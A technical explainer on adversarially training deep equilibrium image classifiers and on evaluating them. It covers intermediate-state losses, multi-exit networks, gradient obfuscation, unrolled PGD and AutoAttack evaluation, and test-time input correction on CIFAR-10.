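Yang and colleagues set weight decay to zero because training failed when they used it. Weight decay pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at each update, and robust image classifiers usually depend on it. With a weight decay of 5e-4, the loss in their early PGD-AT experiments became NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation) after about 20 epochs. They do not explain this failure, which is surprising because smaller weights would normally make a block contract more strongly. They also could not use other common techniques, such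 as the SGD optimiser and stopping soon after the learning rate first drops. Their DEQs therefore differed from the conventional networks they compared them with in training recipe as well as architecture.

PGD-AT also needed a penalty on the size of the Jacobian at the fixed point to stabilise training. With the penalty's strength at 0.4, the value in their 2022 work, training was unstable and robustness was poor. Raising the strength to 2.0 helped. The strength made little difference with TRADES, which they suspect already regularises the network in a similar way.

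The TRADES penalty compares two predictions, so applying the random draw to it also requires choosing the step at which to read each one. The natural extension is to read the clean and attacked runs at the same step i. The penalty then trains the network to keep the attacked run's prediction close to the clean run's at each step, while the clean-image term still trains it to predict the right label at every step. Yang and colleagues suggest that TRADES may suit their methods better than PGD-AT because its penalty resembles the gap between clean and attacked states in the build-up inequality.

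During training, robust accuracy at the last state under ordinary ten-step PGD was higher and steadier with the random-state loss than with output-only training, for both PGD-AT and TRADES. The advantage was much less clear under the stronger final tests. The loss alone raised clean accuracy, but it changed robust accuracy by less than a point, raising it with PGD-AT and lowering it with TRADES.

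### Choosing which states to penalise

Averaging the loss over all eight states would remove the noise of the random draw, but the solver would have to run to the end every time, and each update would need forty recorded applications of the block instead of five. Memory use need not grow, because the computer can process one state at a time and add up the gradients. Because of the extra computation, training would still be slower than with the output-only method, while training with the random draw is faster.

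The losses can also be weighted unequally. *Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives later predictions more weight. It studies multi-exit networks, which are conventional networks with extra classifiers, called exits, attached at several depths. Such a network can classify an easy image at an early exit to save computation. For a 38-layer network with six side exits, the paper sets the weights of the seven losses to 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 2, so the last exit receives 32% of the total weight and the first receives 8%. Someone training a DEQ could get the same balance by sampling later steps more often, and has good reason to if the network always answers from a late state.

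A mean can hide one bad state. If seven losses are zero and the eighth is 2.4, the mean is only 0.3. Training on the worst state would prevent this, since keeping the highest loss small keeps all the others small too:

minimise over θ and Φ the average of [ max over i and δ of L( h(z̃[i]), y ) ]

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues trained with the worst-state loss. In an iterative network, the worst state would often be the first, because its prediction uses the least computation. Most updates would then go to improving a state that the network never uses for its answer. The worst-state loss makes more sense when the network may have to stop at any step.

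### Choosing what the attacker aims at

Because the network makes several predictions, the trainer also has to decide how to generate the attacked images. Hu and colleagues defined three attacks. The single attack raises the loss at one chosen exit, and the average attack raises the mean loss over all exits. The max-average attack runs the single attack on each exit separately, then keeps the perturbation with the highest mean loss over all exits.

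In the three-perturbation example, the average attack returns C, while the max-average attack returns either A or B. With exact solutions to both problems, the average attack would therefore always give a mean loss at least as high as the max-average attack. PGD doesn't solve the problems exactly, and the max-average attack was stronger in some of the tests.

Hu and colleagues call their networks RDI-Nets (robust dynamic inference networks). An image leaves an RDI-Net at the first exit whose prediction entropy is below a threshold. The exits share their early layers, so each exit's weights are a subset of the next exit's. But every layer has its own weights, so the results carry over to DEQs only by analogy.

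The main comparison used the 38-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 with different training attacks. All the adversarially trained versions used the same weighted loss, which covers clean and attacked images at every exit. The training attack used 10 PGD steps and the test attack 20, both within 8/255. The last column is the lowest accuracy under nine attacks: one on each of the seven exits, the average attack and the max-average attack.

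| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Attack on last exit | Average attack | Max-average attack | Worst of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43% | 0.13% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Last exit | 83.74% | 42.74% | 9.14% | 7.15% | 5.58% |
| Average | 82.42% | 47.52% | 42.09% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| Max-average | 83.79% | 49.82% | 43.32% | 43.43% | 43.32% |

The loss for the network in the second row covered every exit, but its training attack targeted only the last one. The network looked as robust as an ordinary one until an attack on the second exit cut its accuracy to 5.58%. Penalising the early predictions helped little because the training images were not difficult for those exits. On MNIST, a smaller network trained the same way had a worst-case accuracy of 60.50%, compared with 96.43% for max-average training.

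The gains over an ordinary network were small. The same 38-layer network with a single exit reached 83.62% clean and 42.29% robust accuracy with PGD-AT. Max-average training improved on this by 0.17 and 1.03 points, with 27% less computation per image. Average training scored 1.20 and 1.76 points below the single-exit network, and Hu and colleagues conjecture that averaging the losses smooths away useful gradients. On MobileNetV2, a more compact network, max-average training raised clean accuracy from 84.42% to 84.91% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 46.99% compared with 46.92%. These comparisons slightly favour the ordinary networks, which each faced only one attack, while the RDI-Nets had to withstand every attack in the set.

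They also do not isolate the effect of the loss. An RDI-Net outputs the prediction of whichever exit is confident enough, so part of its robustness may come from spreading the decision over several classifiers. Hu and colleagues compare it to an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. Early exits also matter more in an RDI-Net than early states do in a DEQ that always takes its output from the same step. If an attack makes the second exit confidently wrong, the RDI-Net outputs that wrong answer, whereas a DEQ continues to iterate.

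The max-average attack also takes a lot of compute. For the seven-exit network, it takes seven PGD runs per batch, or 70 gradient computations instead of 10. A DEQ with eight states would need 80. Attacking one randomly drawn state per batch takes less compute. This leaves out the comparison between perturbations, but over many batches it still trains each state against an attack aimed at it.

### When an attack on one prediction reaches the others

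How much the target matters depends on whether an attack on one exit also fools the others. *NEO-KD* (2023) measured this in a seven-exit network trained on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. It took images that every exit classified correctly, attacked one exit with 50 steps of PGD, and recorded how often the attack also fooled each of the other exits.

The baseline network in this experiment was trained with max-average attacks and an equally weighted loss at every exit. Attacks on one exit transferred mainly to neighbouring exits. Those on the first exit succeeded there 81.55% of the time, but also succeeded on the second exit 29.40% of the time and on the seventh 12.89%. The average success rate over all pairs of different exits was 23.68%.

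Self-distillation is meant to improve the early exits by training them to copy the last one. Combined with adversarial training, however, it made attacks on one exit succeed more often at the others, presumably because exits that learn the same predictions share weaknesses. The average success rate at other exits rose to 33.36%.

*NEO-KD* proposes using two extra penalties together. The first trains the attacked prediction at each exit to match the average of the clean predictions at that exit and its immediate neighbours. The second encourages the exits to make different mistakes by randomly dividing the wrong classes among them for each image. For example, suppose a network has three exits and four classes, and class 1 is correct. The first exit's target could keep only the clean probabilities of classes 1 and 2, while the second exit's target keeps those of classes 1 and 3, and the third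 exit's target keeps those of classes 1 and 4. The penalty rescales each target to sum to one and trains the exit to predict it on the attacked image.

With both penalties, the average success rate at other exits fell to 20.12%. In a three-exit network on CIFAR-10, mean robust accuracy under the average attack rose from 40.04% to 44.20%. This improvement depended on using both penalties, since the neighbour penalty alone gave 40.97% and the penalty for different mistakes alone gave 39.01%, which is below the baseline. Accuracy also fell to 40.06%, losing most of the gain, when the neighbour targets used all three exits instead of just the adjacent ones.

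The advantage on CIFAR-100 was smaller against other attacks, at 4.8 points under 100 steps of PGD and 1.4 points under AutoAttack. Both networks scored far higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger test. This suggests that the standard attacks do not transfer well to networks with several outputs. The results table also lists the same figures for NEO-KD under AutoAttack and another attack, Carlini–Wagner, to two decimal places at all seven exits. At least one of those rows is probably a copying error, so the 1.4-point figure is uncertain.

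The baseline also shows that an equally weighted loss does not always make the deepest prediction the most robust. Under the max-average attack on CIFAR-100, the baseline's robust accuracy was 28.04% at the first exit and 24.77% at the seventh. With NEO-KD, the figures were nearly equal, at 28.37% and 28.54%. Someone training a DEQ who cares mainly about the last state has reason to check it separately, since the mean over all states could improve while the last one gets worse.

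The neighbour penalty would be easy to adapt to an iterative network. The trainer could match the attacked prediction at step i to the clean predictions at steps i − 1, i and i + 1, which would require extra readouts. The penalty for different mistakes is a poor fit because pushing the predictions from late steps apart would work against convergence. A network that settles at a fixed point produces nearly the same state at all its late steps, so the predictions from those steps have to agree, including on the wrong classes.

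Attacks probably also transfer more easily between the states of a DEQ, because the same block and head produce all the predictions. In one of Yang and colleagues' trained networks, the strongest attacks built from each of the eight states gave robust accuracies within about half a point of one another. Most of those attacks used gradients taken after several more applications of the block, which would itself make their targets more alike. The choice of target may therefore matter less for a DEQ than for the RDI-Nets, but a direct comparison would require training the same DEQ with both kinds of attack.

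### Changing the state instead of the input

Latent adversarial training also works on hidden states, but it is a different method. Its attacker changes the state directly and leaves the input alone. With η for the change to the state at step t, and r for its maximum size, the objective is

minimise over θ and Φ the average of [ max over ‖η‖ ≤ r of L( h(final state of the run continued from z[t] + η), y ) ]

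The intermediate-state loss trains the network against changes to the image, while latent adversarial training trains it against changes to an intermediate state. The first method computes the loss from an intermediate state, and the second usually computes it from the output. Their code can look alike because both stop a run partway and work with z[t].

A contracting loop gradually undoes a single change to the state. In the one-number block with a = 0.5, a shift of 0.1 after step 2 shrinks to below 0.002 by step 8, whereas the same shift of the input leaves a gap of 0.199. A single latent attack early in such a run would therefore barely change the output, and output-only training would have almost nothing to correct. To have a larger effect, the attack would have to come near the end or be repeated at every step. In this block, repeating the same shift after every step has the same effect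 as shifting x, because the block adds x to the state.

In larger networks, attacking the state is not equivalent to attacking the image, because many directions in the state may be out of reach for any allowed change to the image. In the two-entry block from the previous section, an attacker who can change only x₁ never moves v, but a latent attacker can shift v by 0.05, which moves u by 0.2 one step later. Training against such shifts could protect the network from unanticipated disturbances in the input. It could also waste training time on states that never occur, and the limit r has no natural value comparable to 8/255 for colour values.

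A trainer could combine the methods by attacking the image, shifting a state partway through the run and computing the loss at a later step. In looped language models, computing a loss at some depth is likewise separate from changing the hidden state there. A trainer can compute a preference loss, which trains the model to favour one response over another, at every depth without changing any of the hidden states.

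## Attacking the trained network to measure its robustness

PGD and AutoAttack can make a DEQ look far more robust than it is, because the gradients they use leave out the solver's intermediate steps. The gradient can be wrong if the solver stopped before reaching a fixed point. Even a correct gradient applies only to the last state, so the attack barely tests predictions from earlier states. Yang and colleagues documented both problems in 2022, and *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* still cites their paper for the correct way to attack DEQs.

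### When the solver has not converged

The fixed-point formula gives the exact gradient only at a fixed point. Suppose the one-number block has a = 2 and runs for three plain steps from zero. With x = 1, its states are 1, 3 and 7, and the true derivative of the last state with respect to x is 7. The formula gives 1/(1 − 2) = −1, which has the wrong sign, so an attacker who follows it changes the image in the direction that lowers the loss.

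Something similar may have happened to the DEQ whose relative error stayed above 0.75, which Yang and colleagues had trained with exact gradients. Its accuracy was 78.24% on clean images, 79.97% after ten steps of PGD, and 80.10% after a thousand. A competent attack cannot raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. With the phantom gradient, ten steps of PGD cut accuracy to 37.07%. Square, which uses no gradients, cut it to 5.95%.

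Two other DEQs of the same size came closer to their fixed points, one because its solver ran for 18 steps and the other because it trained with the phantom gradient:

| Training | Clean | PGD, exact gradient | PGD, phantom gradient | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, 8 steps | 78.24% | 79.97% | 37.07% | 5.95% |
| Exact gradient, 18 steps | 73.16% | 39.92% | 40.00% | 47.20% |
| Phantom gradient, 8 steps | 78.03% | 48.03% | 42.67% | 45.34% |

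In the second and third rows, the best gradient attack beats Square, as expected when the attacker knows the whole network. But in the third row, attacking with the exact gradient overestimates the network's accuracy under attack by more than five points, even though the relative error at the network's last state was only 0.04. Giving the backward solver up to 20 iterations instead of 7 lowered the measured accuracy by only about one point.

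Yang and colleagues also tried to repair the first network by penalising its Jacobian up to eight times as heavily. The relative errors stayed above 0.6, and the Square attack always did more damage than PGD. Using more solver steps worked, but slowed training from 28.3 images per second at 8 steps to 5.3 at 50. Training with the phantom gradient was faster, at 35.4 images per second, so their later experiments use it.

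### The same problem in neural ODEs

Neural ODEs had produced a similar false result two years earlier. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed an ODE block that provably keeps small input changes small, and used it to replace the first layer of a ten-layer image classifier. Trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, this network reached 91.57% clean accuracy and 62.35% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, with perturbations limited to about 8/255. The ordinary version of the classifier, trained with TRADES, reached 76.29% and 45.24%, so the ODE network seemed to have gained robustness without adversarial training or a loss of clean accuracy.

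They then tried two other attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack also follows gradients, but of a loss based on the gap between class scores. It reduced the new network's accuracy to zero and the TRADES network's to 39.77%. SPSA, which uses no gradients, reduced the new network's accuracy to 11.68% and the TRADES network's to 65.97%.

Huang and colleagues traced the false robustness to solvers that adjust their step size as they run. Such a solver estimates its error at each step, for instance by comparing a more accurate solution with a less accurate one, and adjusts the length of the next step to match. A small change to the image therefore also moves the points where the solver evaluates the block. In one example, the end of the first step moved from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 rounds of PGD. Huang and colleagues argue that these shifts disturb the gradient enough to misdirect PGD.

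Larger versions of the network trained with fixed-step solvers had no robustness under PGD, while those trained with adaptive solvers kept between 57.68% and 71.20% over 20 steps. An ordinary neural ODE showed the same contrast. But each solver had its own trained network, so the comparison changes the weights as well as the solver. The Carlini–Wagner and SPSA results come from unchanged networks, but both attacks also replace the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish for reasons unrelated to the solver. The robustness is undoubtedly false, and the adaptive solver is the most likely cause.

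A DEQ using Broyden's method resembles an adaptive ODE solver here, since the input affects the steps the solver takes as well as the result it reaches. Such a network's PGD score can still be unreliable even if the underlying equation is proven stable.

### Estimating gradients along the path

An attacker who targets an intermediate state needs that state's gradient with respect to the image. In 2022, Yang and colleagues proposed two estimates of this gradient.

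The first, the simultaneous adjoint, builds the gradient while the solver runs. The exact gradient depends on a vector u* that satisfies u* = Jᵀu* + ∂L/∂z, where Jᵀ is the transpose of the block's Jacobian at the fixed point. Instead of leaving u* to a second solver run, this method updates the state and an estimate u[n] together, starting from u[0] = 0:

1. Evaluate the Jacobian and the loss gradient at the current state z[n] instead of at z*.
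2. Compute how far u[n] is from satisfying its equation: v[n] = Jᵀu[n] + ∂L/∂z − u[n].
3. Correct it with u[n+1] = u[n] − βB[n]v[n], where B[n] is the approximate inverse that Broyden's method already maintains for the state, and β is a step size.
4. Multiply the estimate by the transposed derivative of f with respect to x, which gives a gradient for the image.

For the one-number block with a = 0.5, x = 1 and the state itself as the loss, Broyden's method produces the states 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, u takes the same values, and 2 is the exact derivative. The estimates are rougher in a real DEQ, and Yang and colleagues tuned β to make the attacks as strong as possible. When they attacked with each u in turn, u[n+1] did the most damage to the prediction from z[n], the state from which the solver computes u[n+1], so the estimates do follow the solver's path.

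The second method, unrolling, applies the phantom-gradient formula to an intermediate state. For state i, K extra steps and damping factor λ, it computes

ẑ[i+j] = (1 − λ)·ẑ[i+j−1] + λ·f(ẑ[i+j−1]; x), for j = 1 to K, starting from ẑ[i] = z[i]

In each round of PGD, the attacker computes the loss after these K steps and backpropagates through them to the image. As in training, the gradient leaves out everything before z[i].

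Unrolling usually gave stronger attacks than the adjoint and was a little faster. An attack on the last state took 5.4 seconds per batch with unrolling and 6.5 with the adjoint. The adjoint attacks were weak even against a DEQ with no adversarial training. Ordinary PGD and the unrolled attacks reduced that network's final accuracy from 92.53% to zero, while the adjoint attacks left it between 3.69% and 11.45%.

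Neither method differentiates through the solver's own steps. The solver takes only eight steps, so an attacker could store them all and backpropagate through Broyden's updates, giving up the DEQ's memory savings. Another option is to change the network. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) describes a DEQ whose gradients are exact by construction, which would give attackers the true gradient as well.

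### Reading the answer from a different state

Even in the converged DEQs, the intermediate states looked more robust than the last one under ordinary PGD. In the phantom-trained network, the third state had 51.90% accuracy, compared with 42.67% for the output. In the network trained with 50 solver steps, the best early state had 73.93% accuracy, about twice the output's 36.70%. Yang and colleagues called this "robustness accumulation" and attributed it to the attacks, which had not directly targeted the intermediate states.

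They nevertheless tried to use the intermediate states as a defence, in two ways. The early-state readout stops the solver at a fixed step and classifies from there. They chose the step whose state had the highest accuracy under ordinary PGD on a development set. The ensemble readout averages all the states and applies the head to the average. This requires only a running total, so neither readout needs more memory.

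The attacker can likewise use the gradient at the last state, the gradient at an intermediate state, or the average of the gradients at all states. Yang and colleagues computed each with both estimation methods. The table below shows the results for the phantom-trained network, DEQ-Large. The three middle columns use PGD with unrolled gradients, and the last column gives the minimum over both estimation methods and both attacks, PGD and AutoAttack.

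| Readout | Clean | Last-state gradient | Intermediate gradient | Averaged gradient | Lowest of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 78.03% | 42.67% | 62.24% | 51.52% | 37.27% |
| Early (third state) | 79.57% | 51.90% | 29.38% | 34.20% | 25.41% |
| Ensemble | 79.67% | 49.02% | 55.10% | 47.12% | 47.12% |

The early-state readout was the least robust of the three when an attack targeted it. Choosing the state that scores best under ordinary PGD partly selects for the state that ordinary PGD attacks least effectively. The drop was even larger in the network with 50 solver steps, from 73.93% to 12.44%.

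The ensemble readout was the most robust, presumably because an attacker must shift the average of eight states, and a change that shifts one may have little effect on another. Yang and colleagues took each readout's accuracy under its most damaging attack and reported the highest of these, 47.12%, as the overall robust accuracy. By the same rule, a DEQ with 48 million parameters scored 51.70%. Both results are slightly below the lowest published scores for conventional networks of similar sizes, which were 48.51% and 52.19% respectively.

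The ensemble's 47.12% may still be too high. Yang and colleagues picked the intermediate attack that most damaged the early-state readout, then applied it to the other two. An intermediate gradient better suited to the ensemble might have lowered its score further.

### One hundred and forty-four attacks

In their 2023 protocol, Yang and colleagues replace this single choice with a search. They unroll from each of the 8 states, for 1 to 9 steps, with a damping factor of 0.5 or 1. This gives 8 × 9 × 2 = 144 versions of ten-step PGD, and they report the lowest accuracy among them. They always read the network's answer from the second-to-last state, which avoids the selection problem of the previous early-state readout.

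For every trained network, the search found stronger attacks than ordinary PGD on the last state. Against the most heavily defended network, the strongest attack unrolled the third state for five steps with a damping factor of 0.5 and reduced accuracy to 55.18%.

The minimum of the 144 accuracies can still overstate robustness, because different attacks may fool different images. If one attack fools half of the test images and another fools the other half, the accuracy under each is 50%, and so is the minimum of the two, but an attacker who can try both fools every image. A stricter measure would count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all 144 attacks. This need not require running more attacks, only recording which images each one fooled.

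The search also covered only PGD. For AutoAttack, Yang and colleagues used the setting that had worked best with PGD, but the choice of setting mattered more for AutoAttack. APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD inside AutoAttack, left the defended network with between 53.29% and 53.92% accuracy in the four settings they tried with five unrolling steps. With four, six or seven steps, accuracy was about 57%, so APGD was weaker than plain PGD. Training also used five unrolling steps, though the paper does not explain the pattern. Testing only six steps would have overstated the network's robustness by more than three points.

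### Why the two papers disagree

In 2022, the strongest attack on the early-state readout started from the first state and took a single undamped step (λ = 1). In 2023, Yang and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 always gave stronger attacks. The most heavily defended network had 59.14% accuracy under the best undamped attack, four points higher than under the best damped attack.

The attacks in the papers had different targets. The 2022 readout used the third state, which a change aimed at the first state soon affects. The 2023 readout used a state near the end of the run, where a good attack needs a gradient that accounts for many steps, and damping makes long unrolling more reliable. For example, in the one-number block with a = −1.2, plain iteration diverges, but Broyden's method still finds the fixed point, whose derivative with respect to x is 0.45. Unrolling one to four undamped steps gives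 estimates of 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49 for this derivative, with the sign flipping each time. With λ = 0.5, the first three estimates are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455. This is consistent with the 2023 results, where the best attack from every state used one step without damping and between four and eight with it.

The papers also disagree about AutoAttack, which should normally be at least as strong as PGD. In the 2022 experiments, it was often weaker. With the averaged gradient, PGD reduced the early-state readout's accuracy to 34.20%, while AutoAttack reduced it only to 49.74%. Yang and colleagues explained that AutoAttack overfits to the gradient it receives, so its images transfer poorly to predictions from other states. AutoAttack was stronger when the gradient suited the readout. With the last-state gradient, it reduced the final readout's accuracy to 37.27%, compared with 42.67% for PGD.

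AutoAttack's default behaviour may have contributed. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that AutoAttack by default returns the original image when it fails to fool the network. It also does not try to make a wrong prediction more confident once it has found one. Both behaviours are harmless when the attacked prediction is also the one being tested. If AutoAttack optimises against one readout and the evaluation uses another, many of the "attacked" images may be unmodified, and others may barely cross the first readout's decision boundary.

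In 2023, AutoAttack usually beat PGD on the TRADES-trained networks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to their wider search, which let them avoid the least accurate gradients. For DEQs, AutoAttack therefore deserves its reputation as the stronger test only when the attacker has first found a good gradient for it to use.

### When the defence changes the input

The 2023 paper combines the intermediate-state loss with a second defence that operates at test time. After every two solver steps, this defence changes the input through ten small gradient steps that lower the prediction entropy, then recomputes the state. This makes inference about eight times slower, reducing it from 94.9 to 11.7 images per second. Because the network classifies a changed version of the supplied image, the attacker has to account for the change when designing the attack.

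Croce and colleagues re-examined nine defences that optimise something at test time. Every one was less robust than its paper had reported, and none of the five that started from an adversarially trained network improved on it. Four of the nine cases bear on DEQs:

| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Same network without it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE layer with stable equilibria | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | Images attacked with APGD on the undefended network |
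| Cleaning the image with a self-supervised loss | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | Averaging gradients over the partly cleaned images |
| Raising confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | An attack that uses only predicted labels |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | Differentiating through the whole defence |

In the first case, the stable neural ODE had 60.9% accuracy on AutoAttack images made on the undefended network, because most of those images were unchanged originals. When Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD on every image and kept the perturbations that maximised the loss, accuracy fell to 52.2%, below that of the undefended network. In the second case, they used much the same idea as the averaged gradient for DEQs.

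Yang and colleagues followed several of Croce and colleagues' recommendations by transferring attacks between networks with and without the test-time defence and by running APGD and Square. They left out BPDA, which computes the gradient using a simple stand-in for a part of the defence that is hard to differentiate. They justified this by saying that Croce and colleagues had called BPDA unnecessary for the generative cleaning method. But for that method, Croce and colleagues replaced BPDA with something stronger, the gradient through the entire defence. The unrolling formula, as written, contains no gradient through the input corrections.

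The transfer results give another reason for doubt. The network with both defences had 55.19% accuracy under attacks made on the network with the intermediate-state loss alone, and 55.18% under attacks designed for both defences. Accounting for the test-time defence made the attack almost no stronger, whereas Croce and colleagues advise that an attack designed for a defence should be clearly stronger than one that ignores it. The defence may be hard to exploit, or the attack may not have been adapted to it effectively.

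Square left about 67% accuracy, well above the gradient attacks. This is less reassuring than it would normally be, because Square uses the network's confidence scores, and a defence that lowers prediction entropy raises confidence. Croce and colleagues found that this made Square less effective against the confidence-raising defence in the table. They used RayS instead, which needs only the predicted label, and it removed the whole apparent gain. Unlike that defence, the DEQ version can change the later states and so the final decision, so it may do some good. Tests with RayS and with gradients through the corrections would be more informative than Square.

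These doubts apply to results that include the test-time defence. The intermediate-state loss changes only the training, so when it is used without that defence, the 144 attacks target a fixed network with no defence altering its input.

### A checklist for evaluators

General warning signs of gradient obfuscation are a useful start. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) works through the five standard ones. It is suspicious if single-step attacks beat iterative ones, if attacks without access to the network beat those with it, if larger perturbations do not lower accuracy, if even very large ones do not bring it to zero, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss. The unconverged DEQ showed the second sign plainly. The converged ones did not show it at the output, although their early states were still hiding most of their weakness. An iterative network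 therefore needs further checks:

1. **Confirm convergence.** Measure the relative error at the last state for attacked images as well as clean ones. Then compare the gradient with the slope measured directly, by moving the image slightly in a random direction and back and recording the loss. *DRIFT* (2025) did this for an image classifier with ten random directions per image and three step sizes. For the block with a = 2, the measured slope would be 7 and the formula's answer −1.
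2. **Attack every readout.** Aim at each state from which the network might answer, and at the average if it uses one. Try several unrolling lengths and damping factors for each, and repeat the search for APGD instead of reusing the best PGD setting.
3. **Test each attack on every readout.** The strongest attack on the third state of DEQ-Large came from the first state. Keep the perturbation with the highest loss even when it fails on its original target, so that no clean images slip into the test.
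4. **Include an attack without gradients.** Square is enough for many networks. If the defence raises confidence, use one that needs only the predicted label.
5. **Report the minimum.** Give the lowest accuracy for the readout that the network actually uses, and preferably count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. Croce and colleagues counted this way when they transferred attacks to the stable neural ODE.

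## What the loss does to clean and robust accuracy

Alone, the intermediate-state loss made Yang and colleagues' DEQs more accurate on clean images but barely changed their robust accuracy. The larger robustness gains in their 2023 paper come from networks that also correct the image at test time. Unlike the loss, this correction doesn't change the weights, so the two effects need to be described separately.

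### The loss on its own

All four networks below use the same multiscale DEQ, trained on CIFAR-10, with predictions read from the second-to-last state. The PGD column gives the lowest accuracy across the 144 attacks described in the previous section.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, output only | 77.89% | 49.45% | 47.58% | 47.58% |
| PGD-AT, intermediate-state loss | 78.93% | 48.18% | 48.09% | 48.09% |
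| TRADES, output only | 74.92% | 50.46% | 50.33% | 50.33% |
| TRADES, intermediate-state loss | 77.64% | 51.10% | 49.64% | 49.64% |

The loss raised clean accuracy by 1.04 points with PGD-AT and by 2.72 with TRADES. Its effect on robust accuracy was less consistent. With PGD-AT, it lowered accuracy under PGD by 1.27 points and raised it under AutoAttack by 0.51. With TRADES, it raised accuracy under PGD by 0.64 points and lowered it under AutoAttack by 0.69. AutoAttack was the stronger attack on all four networks, so it determines the last column, where the loss appears to help PGD-AT and hurt TRADES.

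The loss looks better under a weaker test. Against ordinary PGD aimed at the last state, adding the loss raised the PGD-AT network's accuracy from 50.55% to 51.05% and the TRADES network's from 51.92% to 52.67%. The PGD-AT gain disappeared once the attacker could also target intermediate states. This wider search lowered accuracy by another 2.87 points for the network trained with the loss, but by only 1.10 points for the output-only network. Since the loss is supposed to train those intermediate states, one would have hoped for a smaller drop in the network that used it.

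Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error (mistakes on clean images) and boundary error (correct answers lost under attack), which makes the pattern clearer. Boundary error here is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, provided that no attack turns a wrong answer into a right one.

| Training | Natural error | Boundary error, PGD | Boundary error, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, output only | 22.11% | 28.44% | 30.31% |
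| PGD-AT, intermediate-state loss | 21.07% | 30.75% | 30.84% |
| TRADES, output only | 25.08% | 24.46% | 24.59% |
| TRADES, intermediate-state loss | 22.36% | 26.54% | 28.00% |

The loss reduced natural error with both recipes and increased boundary error in all four comparisons. Of every 100 clean images that the TRADES network classified correctly, about 67 were still classified correctly under AutoAttack with output-only training, and about 64 with the loss. So the loss helped the network classify more clean images correctly, but the number of those that an attacker could make it misclassify rose by about the same amount.

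### How much of this could be chance

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the change in the lower robust score is 51 more images classified correctly with PGD-AT and 69 fewer with TRADES. The clean gains are 104 images with PGD-AT and 272 with TRADES.

Suppose that exactly one of the two networks in a comparison is right on each of 1,500 images. If each network were equally likely to be the right one, their numbers of correct answers would typically differ by about 39 images by chance, the square root of 1,500. The robust changes are 1.3 and 1.8 times that size, and the clean gains are 2.7 and 7 times. The real number of such images could be higher or lower, but it would have to be implausibly large for the choice of test images to explain the clean gain with TRADES.

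Results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Yang and colleagues report one figure for each configuration, with no repeated runs or error bars, so readers can't tell how much a second run would have differed.

Small changes to the training recipe can also affect robust accuracy more than the loss did. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that a slightly different weight decay can reduce robust accuracy by more than 7%, and warned that such effects could outweigh the benefit of a proposed defence. The DEQ baseline was similarly sensitive to such choices. Yang and colleagues' large DEQ, trained with PGD-AT and phantom gradients but without the new loss, had 42.67% accuracy under ordinary PGD in 2022 and 50.55% in their 2023 version. The two versions take the answer from different states and probably use Jacobian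 penalties of different strengths.

The uncertainty in the measurement is larger than the effect. On the most heavily defended DEQ, changing only the number of unrolling steps in APGD moved the result by over three points. A half-point difference could change sign just because the AutoAttack setting suited one of these four networks slightly better than another. The true effect of the loss on worst-case accuracy could be slightly positive, slightly negative or zero.

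### Correcting the image as the network runs

The test-time method, input entropy reduction, changes the supplied image while the solver is running to lower the prediction entropy, which tends to be higher for attacked images. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. Run the solver for two steps on the supplied image.
2. Hold the state fixed, apply the block to it once, and compute the entropy of the resulting prediction.
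3. Compute the gradient of that entropy with respect to the image, and move the image a small step in the direction that lowers it. Clip any colour value that is now more than 8/255 from the supplied image.
4. Repeat items 2 and 3 until the image has moved ten times.
5. Recompute the latest solver step with the changed image, then continue for two more steps and correct the image again.

The corrections happen after steps 2, 4, 6 and 8, so classifying one image takes 40 extra gradient computations. They rely on input injection, because changing the image partway through would have no effect on a network that read it only once.

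The correction lowers entropy without using the right label, so it strengthens whichever class is ahead. With two classes, a probability of 0.6 for the right class gives an entropy of 0.67, and raising it to 0.7 lowers the entropy to 0.61. But a probability of 0.4 also gives an entropy of 0.67, and lowering the entropy from there moves the probability towards 0.3. The correction therefore helps when the right class still leads at the time it is applied, but it can reinforce a mistake when the wrong class leads.

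Robust accuracy therefore depends on when the corrections are made. Yang and colleagues varied the schedule on the TRADES network with the intermediate-state loss, which had 51.10% accuracy under PGD without correction. One round of ten moves after the last step, step 8, raised this to 52.83%. Adding a round after step 4 raised it to 54.85%, and the default four rounds gave 55.18%. Correcting after every step gave 55.07%, no better than the default. The rounds after steps 4 and 8 gave 3.75 points of the default schedule's 4.08-point gain, and slightly more than half of those 3.75 points came from the round after step 4.

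The table below shows the same four trained networks with the correction switched on.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, output only | 77.51% | 51.62% | 49.31% |
| PGD-AT, intermediate-state loss | 80.63% | 49.22% | 43.79% |
| TRADES, output only | 73.80% | 51.41% | 50.52% |
| TRADES, intermediate-state loss | 78.89% | 55.18% | 51.50% |

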